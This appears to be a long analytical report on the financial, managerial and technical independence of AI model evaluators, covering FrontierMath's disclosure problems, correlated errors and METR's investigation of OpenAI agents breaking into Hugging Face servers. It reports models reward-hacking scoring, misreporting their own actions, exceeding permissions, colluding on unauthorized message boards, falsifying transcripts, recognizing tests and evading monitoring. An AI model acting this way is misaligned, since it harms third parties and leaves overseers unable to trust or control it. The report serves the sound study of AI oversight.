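Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people using them or secretly pursue their own goals. It began as a nonprofit project with charitable support, including a $2,178,700 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Apollo Research (2026) said it could not meet the growing demand for its work as a nonprofit.

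Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the organization's financial rules. Apollo generally asks clients to pay market rates and never lets payment depend on the outcome. It refuses other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer takes no part in that developer's evaluation.

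These are sensible rules for evaluation fees, but Apollo published them two months before announcing its new business. A separate product team now builds software that monitors AI agents as they write code. Apollo is prioritizing customers at the frontier of building or using such agents, and these could include the developers it evaluates. A developer that receives a harsh report might buy its monitoring software elsewhere. Apollo could also gain from reports that make a developer's existing monitoring look weak. Apollo can keep an employee who owns shares in a developer off an evaluation, but it can't use this approach to remove a conflict of interest that the whole company shares.

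Apollo's main safeguard is a "mission director", who holds one of its three board seats. This director is independent of the company and its funders and may put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The other two directors could presumably outvote him.

Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In November 2026, OpenAI chose it, along with Apollo, METR and Transluce, to work inside the company. OpenAI said its own researchers would be the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. That seems right. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is mostly a service to OpenAI and only partly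 a check on it.

Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence. But an evaluator that might one day want to sell itself has a reason to stay on good terms with a likely buyer, even if its fees never depend on its results.

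Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. This stake doesn't cancel out Goodfire's ties to OpenAI, because a tie to a competitor doesn't make an evaluator neutral.

### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

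Losing one AI developer's business would hurt a small evaluator with three or four clients, but it would do little harm to a large consulting firm like Accenture, which has thousands. Accenture also has the staff to evaluate far more systems than specialists such as METR or Apollo could.

But Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's model, and bad news about Claude's safety could hurt that business. If the new practice evaluates Claude, Anthropic will have helped create its own evaluator. Other developers may object to having their models evaluated by a competitor's partner. The practice has less of a conflict when it checks how a bank or hospital uses AI, as long as the system doesn't run on Claude.

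### The government bodies

The AI Security Institute belongs to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, so a developer can't threaten to stop paying them. The Future of Life Institute lists both among GPT-5's testers. CAISI examined the model's safeguards and its abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. The British institute covered the same areas and tried to break through the safeguards. It also tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs that the model might act against its developer's wishes.

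Government institutes and charities that test models both still need developers to cooperate. In early 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that a few developers took part voluntarily and that evaluators across the field depended on their goodwill. A developer probably finds it harder to refuse a government than a charity, because governments can regulate it and are often its customers. But an institute that can't demand access to a model still has a reason to avoid upsetting the company that provides it.

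Governments also have their own interests. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute that June and gave it new duties, including assessing AI systems from rival countries. Officials who want American companies to win may be tempted to judge Chinese models more harshly than American ones.

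Neither change shows that officials altered a test result. An elected government also answers for its priorities to far more people than a foundation or a venture investor does. But a new minister can redirect an institute quickly. Because the British institute helps fund METR, a change in British policy could also affect an evaluator that takes no money from developers.

The seven evaluators come closest to one another on technical independence and differ most in how they are funded.

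| Evaluator | Financial independence | Managerial independence | Technical independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mostly donations; no developer money, but free use of models | Sets priorities within the access a developer agrees to | Own methods and staff; uses developers' models in its engineering |
| SecureBio | Some developers cover its costs | Chooses its methods and writes its own public reports | Own tests, some of them private |
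| Transluce | About 20% earned income, plus donations | Needs developers' consent to study unreleased models | Own tools, open to public inspection |
| Apollo Research | Evaluation fees, investors and some charitable money | Agrees each project with the developer | Own methods; also sells monitoring software |
| Goodfire | Investors, including Anthropic | Current OpenAI work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Own tools for studying a model's internal workings |
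| AI Security Institute | Public money | Ministers set priorities; developers grant early access | Own tests and staff |
| CAISI | Public money | Commerce Department sets priorities; developers grant early access | Own tests and staff |

### Ties that don't appear in the accounts

Many people who evaluate AI companies used to work for them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI. He is also the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, one of the most detailed arguments for such audits.

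Evaluators who used to work for a developer know how it operates and where it might cut corners. They may also have friends there or still own its shares. Those who own shares could lose money by writing a report that delays the developer's next model. A waiting period before they evaluate the company does not by itself remove that conflict, because they can keep their shares after leaving.

AVERI and METR disagree about whether to accept donations from current employees of AI companies. According to The Decoder, AVERI's first $7.5 million included money from people at AI companies, who Brundage said wanted more accountability. METR would have refused those donations. Taking an employee's money differs from taking the company's, because the employee may be acting against the employer's wishes. But AI companies pay many of their staff in shares, so an employee's donation may still come from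 the company's success.

AVERI, which campaigns for audits, received a donation from a specialized insurer that gains from them, the AI Underwriting Company. Brundage said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that the insurer writes standards and sees auditing as a way to check whether companies comply with them. An insurer wants accurate information about what it insures, so this conflict of interest seems milder than a developer's. It could still lead auditors to concentrate on risks that cause insurance claims.

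Some evaluators or their donors own stakes in the AI industry. Epoch AI's *Our funding* states that Epoch, a research nonprofit that tests models' abilities, holds AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch reasons that these stocks would rise in the scenarios where its work matters most. It also received $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Neither fact implies that Epoch favors anyone, but a check limited to payments from developers would miss both.

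Evaluators' dependence on developers for continued access may be the most important tie, and it involves no money. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator that loses access to one loses a large part of what it studies. METR is as exposed to this risk as Apollo, even though METR takes no fees.

Evaluators also accept limits on what they can say in exchange for access. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Staff must not comment on AI companies based on nonpublic information. No developer would share its secrets without rules like these, but they prevent some of the best-informed outsiders from joining a public argument about a company, except through reports whose terms they have negotiated with it.

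### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI funded, is a well-documented case of poor disclosure in AI evaluation. Epoch AI wanted problems that would challenge the best models, and it approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI paid for 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. It also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement.

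More than 60 mathematicians contributed and signed confidentiality agreements. To prevent leaks, Epoch told them not to email the problems or put them into common online editing tools. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one, and many knew nothing about the funding.

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the funding, but OpenAI had not yet agreed. Leading models then scored below 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored a little over 25% (Fortune, 2025). That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

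The details came out in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that Epoch had not kept contributors informed. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in reply, saying Epoch should have negotiated harder and refused any agreement that prevented it from being open with the mathematicians. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

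Several people thought a verbal promise wasn't enough, and some doubted that a written one would help much. A developer can benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose OpenAI ran ten experimental versions of a model on FrontierMath, kept the one with the highest score, developed it further, and then repeated the process. OpenAI would never have trained the model on the answers, but the final score would still overstate how well the model solves new problems.

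Besiroglu pointed to a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, which Epoch could use to check OpenAI's results. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set and had not yet verified the 25% figure. Glazer believed the score was genuine, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm it when the company announced it.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released. It scored about 10%, according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*.

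The difference could have several innocent explanations. OpenAI tested an earlier version of o3, before its public release. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may also have given the model better supporting software or more computing time. OpenAI used 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290.

The change in problems probably can't account for the whole gap. If o3 solved 25% of 180 problems, it solved 45. Suppose the later set included all 180 and o3 failed every new problem:

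*45 ÷ 290 ≈ 16%*

That is still well above Epoch's result of about 10%, so something else must also have differed, most likely the model version or the amount of computing power.

OpenAI's announcement supports this explanation. Glazer later noted that it contained two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. The lower score is consistent with Epoch's result. Glazer didn't know what produced the higher one, but was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that performance from the model. OpenAI's headline figure may therefore have been accurate but misleading, because it came from a setup that customers couldn't use.

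Later tests offer some evidence on whether OpenAI's access inflated its scores. If it did, OpenAI's models should score higher on problems whose solutions the company has than on problems whose solutions Epoch withholds.

| Model and problem set | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, hardest problems | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, hardest problems | 25% | 55% |
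| GPT-5.4 Pro, other problems | 52% | 42% |

On the hardest FrontierMath problems, both models did better where OpenAI lacked the solutions, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. However, there are only 48 of these problems, and the ones Epoch AI held back may be easier. The figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

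On the other problems, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 percentage points higher on those for which OpenAI had the solutions. Epoch reports that this difference is not statistically significant. But Epoch withheld the solutions to only 53 of the 290 problems, so chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the gap were at least roughly 15 points. These results make large-scale cheating by the newer models unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest advantage, and they don't cover o3.

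Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. Its benchmark pages now carry a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and published a score of 2% on the 48 hardest problems. Technical faults interrupted the test on 8 of them, so the true score may have been somewhat higher.

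Epoch AI still works for developers. It lists two further projects for OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data, and has also worked for Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI is far from its largest source of money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch made a mistake in 2024 by accepting terms that let a developer own the test and keep its role secret, and more charitable funding alone would not have fixed those terms.

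FrontierMath also contained errors that had little to do with who paid for it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a new version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Models' scores rose across the board, but their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Secrecy had kept AI companies other than OpenAI from training on the problems, but it had also kept most mathematicians from checking them.

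## When developers and outsiders test the same model

OpenAI and Epoch AI published different FrontierMath scores for o3, but they had tested different versions of the model on different sets of problems. Many comparisons between developers and outside evaluators have this flaw, so a disagreement may have nothing to do with who ran the test.

In a fair comparison, both teams would test the same version of a model with the same safeguards and computing budget. Each would finalize its result before seeing the other's. They would also have to publish both results every time. Otherwise, the developer could withhold embarrassing results, creating the same publication bias found in drug trials.

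Researchers would also want a third team, drawn from the developer's own staff but with no part in the first evaluation. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether outsiders found more problems because of their independence or because any second team would have. The record of NASA's Shuttle checkers can't separate these explanations either. Researchers would also need a way to check the teams' findings, either by planting a dangerous ability in the model or by watching what it did after release. They would have to repeat all this for dozens of models before the averages meant much.

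### What each side reports

It is easier to compare what developers and outsiders choose to write about. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) does this for seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It covers 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. A report scored 0 on a topic it ignored, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result.

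Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap appeared on all seven topics. Adjusted for the year and the type of developer, the odds of a higher score were about 9 to 100 times greater for outside evaluations, depending on the topic.

Much of that gap probably comes from how the team chose its sample. It included outside papers that covered one of these topics and had passed peer review, but it included developers' reports because a model had been released. A developer's report therefore scored zero on every topic it didn't cover.

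The changes within individual companies are more convincing. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Across the sample, reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown they could report them. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that build models. One said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Another said companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

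Outside evaluations also have gaps. Outsiders had published almost nothing on the labor behind developers' data and moderation, since only the company knows whom it hired and on what terms. Developers covered this labor in only 8% of their release reports. Outsiders also concentrated on popular models, mostly American ones.

Reuel and colleagues scored how detailed reports were, and a detailed report can still be wrong. They also left out evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which mostly deal with other risks, such as biological weapons. Their study is good evidence that developers neglect subjects that could embarrass them, but it can't show whether someone else running a developer's hacking test would get a similar score.

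### The December 2026 hacking tests

OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. In August 2026, the company said that early in-house results for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, were strong enough that it could not rule out this level.

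Irregular, an outside security company, was more reassuring. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on avoiding detection, about the same as Sol. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

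The AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model on a harder target. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems.

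AISI had unusually good access. It tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before release, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. It tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same network, also without those safeguards.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
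| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the Critical level. The evidence is mostly relevant to the second part of OpenAI's definition, a new attack on a hardened target. A test on one simulated network can't show that a model would succeed against "many" real ones.

An error in setting up the network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, according to AISI's admission quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models could reach some protected systems without first breaking into the computers meant to block access. The result therefore overstates how well they would have done against the intended network, and nobody can say by how much until someone repeats the test without the error.

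Twelve successes in 12 runs are very strong evidence about this particular network. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, that result would happen less than 5% of the time. But repeating a test reduces only the uncertainty that comes from luck. All 12 runs took place on a network with the same mistake in it, and 100 more runs on that network would not have corrected for it.

If the network had the same fault when AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, that model's failures show that the fault alone wasn't enough to make the task easy. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. These models are probably much better at hacking, even if the exact result is unreliable.

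Zorz lists other limits that AISI acknowledged. The network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. But AISI also acknowledged that the models might have been more dangerous with better supporting software, a bigger budget or human help.

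AISI's and OpenAI's assessments agree, but they may be less independent than they look. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, four days after AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have known something about AISI's results when it settled on its own rating. OpenAI's concern about GPT-6 Astra, at least, came much earlier, in August.

OpenAI was more worried about GPT-6 Astra than Irregular, one of the outside evaluators, so the case doesn't fit a simple pattern of developers playing down danger and outsiders exposing it. Irregular and AISI may not disagree, since each chose its own targets and "hardened" has no standard meaning. Still, a reader who had seen only Irregular's report could have concluded that well-defended networks were safe from this model.

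AISI's test also didn't check OpenAI's claims about its safeguards, because AISI switched them off. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests that were designed to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The risk to the public depends on both the model's ability and its safeguards, since an attacker who can't get past the safeguards gains little from that ability. OpenAI says outsiders also tried to break the safeguards, but the 91.5% comes from the company's own collection of attacks, and a new attack could produce a very different figure.

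### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but testing by its own staff stopped the release. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it had dropped the plan because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal why the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its permissions. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services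 when that might be unsafe.

This is good evidence that in-house testing can stop a release even when the company has a commercial reason to go ahead. The testers were not financially or managerially independent of OpenAI, but they still reported unfavorable results, and the company acted on them. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a new release over safety.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that in-house testing usually works. The public hears about a model that a company shelves, but may never hear about staff concerns that managers dismissed. OpenAI also had more reason than usual to be careful after a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving. And the public account of what went wrong comes from OpenAI, so outsiders can't easily judge how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was than models already on sale.

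Developers have the advantage of being able to test a model earlier than outsiders. OpenAI says it put GPT-6 Astra through an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as people want) that could have blocked even the company's own staff from using it. An outside evaluator that first sees a model shortly before its public release can't prevent harm from its use inside the company months earlier.

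### Findings that came from outsiders

Some findings have come from outside evaluators. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, its system card included results from METR, which had access to the model through OpenAI's servers for about three weeks before release. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in 1% to 2% of attempts by exploiting how METR's tasks were scored.

Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 and found that it often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, such as running code on a laptop. OpenAI's system card reported how often o3 got facts wrong, which is a different problem. About a year and a half later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for two reasons, one of which was that the model made false reports about its own actions. By then OpenAI was testing for this kind of dishonesty itself.

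During hacking tests, AISI also documented 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, behavior it wasn't mainly looking for, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

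These cases support only limited conclusions. Anthropic and Meta had separately reported that models broke out of closed environments in their own internal tests, so AISI was not alone in seeing models exceed their instructions. A developer may also leave a subject to an outside evaluator because it knows the evaluator will cover it. But METR and Transluce both found their problems by examining how o3 worked, instead of only counting its correct answers. A second team that ran the same tests as OpenAI and compared final scores could have missed both problems.

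### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Two checks that each miss a problem one time in ten will both miss it one time in a hundred only if they fail independently. This means that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely.

Software engineers tested this assumption in the 1980s. Some had proposed making critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar readings to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

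Each version had to pass 200 test inputs before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs.

Knight and Leveson wanted to know how often two or more versions would fail on the same input. Let *p₁* be the first version's chance of failing on a random input, *p₂* the second's, and so on. If the versions fail independently, then:

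*chance that none fails = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇)*

*chance that exactly one fails = the sum, over all 27 versions, of that version's p × the chance that the other 26 succeed*

*expected joint failures = 1,000,000 × (1 − chance that none fails − chance that exactly one fails)*

At the measured failure rates, this comes to about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed together.

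The students had worked separately, so copying doesn't explain the result. Some of them made the same mistake. For example, more than one compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in pure mathematics, but rounding in the program could produce the wrong answer. Some inputs were also harder than others, and different mistakes tended to show up on those same inputs.

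In the experiment, a second version would have exposed about 98% of the first one's failures. Averaged over every possible pair, a single version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while both versions failed on only about 13. But if failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together less than once, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of more than 30.

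The participants were students who wrote only one kind of program, so the factor of ten is not a general rule. More broadly, independence is very hard to prove. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software has to be extremely reliable, no experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently. They also consider the informal arguments for assuming independence too weak.

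### Shared mistakes in AI evaluations

AI evaluators have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did. They read the same papers, hire from the same small group of people and often use the same public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). If a benchmark contains wrong answers, everyone who uses it will make the same errors. If a developer has trained its model on the questions, the score will be too high no matter who runs the test.

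Evaluators can also share a weak method of drawing out what a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's network used 73.1 million tokens. If the developer and an outside evaluator had both stopped their runs at 50 million, both would have counted at least half of the successful runs as failures, and each would have seen the other's result as confirmation of its own. Both might have chosen that limit for the same reason, such as cost.

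Many evaluators now use AI models to grade other models' answers, because people are too slow and expensive to read them all. Two organizations that use different graders may still get the same wrong grades. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

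*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models used as graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Switching to another company's grader may therefore help less than it appears to. Having people check a random sample of the grades would better test whether the grader works.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could mislead every evaluator. Even if the developer and the outsider used different questions and graders, both would still see the good behavior.

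In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They had models judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from a real conversation or task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The models were better at recognizing tests when they acted as agents than when they only chatted, which is unfortunate because much of the concern about dangerous models is about agents.

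Those models were asked directly whether something was a test, and a model might not consider this without prompting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote without prompting that it might be in a test.

Both figures are more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since. It has also become harder to tell from what a model writes whether it recognizes a test. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitoring under adversarial conditions. So if newer models wrote less about tests, that would not be good evidence that they recognize fewer of them.

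eWeek also reports that, in OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. That could be a real improvement. It could also partly reflect a better ability to recognize evaluations, and an outside evaluator with equally artificial tests couldn't tell the difference.

This problem affects reassuring results much more than alarming ones. A model can deliberately do badly on a hacking test, but it can't break into a network unless it has the skill. AISI's finding that the Astra models broke in would stand even if the models had recognized the simulation immediately. A clean result on an honesty test is much easier to doubt. Evaluators can reduce the problem by basing tests on real tasks or by studying a model's internal workings. A second evaluator that does this will learn more than one that writes another set of obviously artificial scenarios.

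### When a second evaluation adds information

A second evaluation adds the most if it can catch what the first one missed. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models have some dangerous ability. An evaluator finds it in 140 of them, misses it in 60 and never raises a false alarm. It passes 860 models, so a model that passes has a 7% chance of being dangerous:

*60 ÷ 860 ≈ 7%*

Now suppose a second evaluator is just as good and its mistakes are completely unrelated to the first one's. It catches 42 of the remaining 60 dangerous models and misses 18. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing both evaluations falls to about 2%:

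*18 ÷ 818 ≈ 2%*

If the second evaluator has all the same blind spots, it misses the same 60 models and the chance stays at 7%. If it catches only 10 of the 60, the chance falls to about 6%. In all three cases, readers would see two clean reports from separate organizations, and each evaluator would have a 70% success rate on its own. Readers could tell the cases apart only by knowing how the evaluators worked.

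To learn the most from a second evaluation, a company should choose one that uses different methods from the first. An in-house team that invents new attacks might learn more about a model than an outside firm that reruns a public benchmark. Outsiders are more likely to bring different methods if they design their own tests, so technical independence matters more here than who pays for the evaluation.

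Rerunning the same test, as the spot checks in Gujarat did, can help check whether the original testers were honest and careful, but it won't reveal a weakness in the test's design.

Rerunning the Astra models on AISI's network with the setup error corrected would show how much the error had helped them. A separate team would learn more about the models' general ability by testing them on another hardened network that it built itself, preferably one with human defenders.

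## METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, hundreds of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI then let three outside researchers into its offices to study what the agents had done and why. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts this as only the second time outside evaluators had worked inside a frontier developer.

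### Why OpenAI let outsiders in

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst in depth. It wanted independent researchers to run those investigations or at least review them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, so the two had probably been talking already.

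OpenAI had practical reasons to agree. Its own investigation was still under way, and the company later used METR's work in its report. An outside account would also be more credible than OpenAI's own.

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use.

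### What METR could investigate

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on. The first six cover which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The last, which OpenAI asked METR to add, was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior.

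METR could not investigate three questions it had proposed: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the company's response were also out of scope.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR read were from 7 July or later. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into its systems after 13 July. METR could not investigate either, so it could describe how the agents behaved during the attack but not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

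### Six days on site

OpenAI originally invited METR's team for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It gave the team messages the agents had exchanged, along with transcripts, which record everything an agent did and its reasoning at each step. The team had about 80 transcripts at first and about 285 by the end of the visit. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so METR didn't know how much was missing.

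During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, METR's team found a way to check how much of the relevant activity it had seen. It took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and only 3 of those appeared to come from agents whose transcripts METR had. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that METR had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

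METR had already asked for more data on 3 August, but had offered to publish without it if the report explained the gap. OpenAI had accepted that offer because collecting the data would take a long time. After the check, OpenAI collected about 1,200 transcripts and invited the team back for 15 and 16 August. METR drew another 100 messages and traced 99 of them to agents in the larger set. Some transcripts were incomplete, so METR estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

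The extra records led to one of the report's three main conclusions, that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The team discovered this only on its third visit, so a report based on the planned two days would have missed it. OpenAI deserves credit for letting the team return, but METR's access depended on OpenAI's willingness to keep helping.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which METR could not use. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore couldn't rerun the same situation on the model with changes, such as different instructions, which would have been the most direct way to find out what caused the behavior.

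METR also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to request what it wanted. It relied on OpenAI's word on several points. For example, OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts and that the agents had taken no critical steps during a period in late June and early July for which METR had no records. METR saw no sign that anyone had edited the transcripts.

### The AI agents that read the records

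Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that ran the other 5% or so of the attackers. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the team could only spot-check. METR also had them search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior, but it didn't have time to absorb much of what three of the searches found.

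The analysis agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

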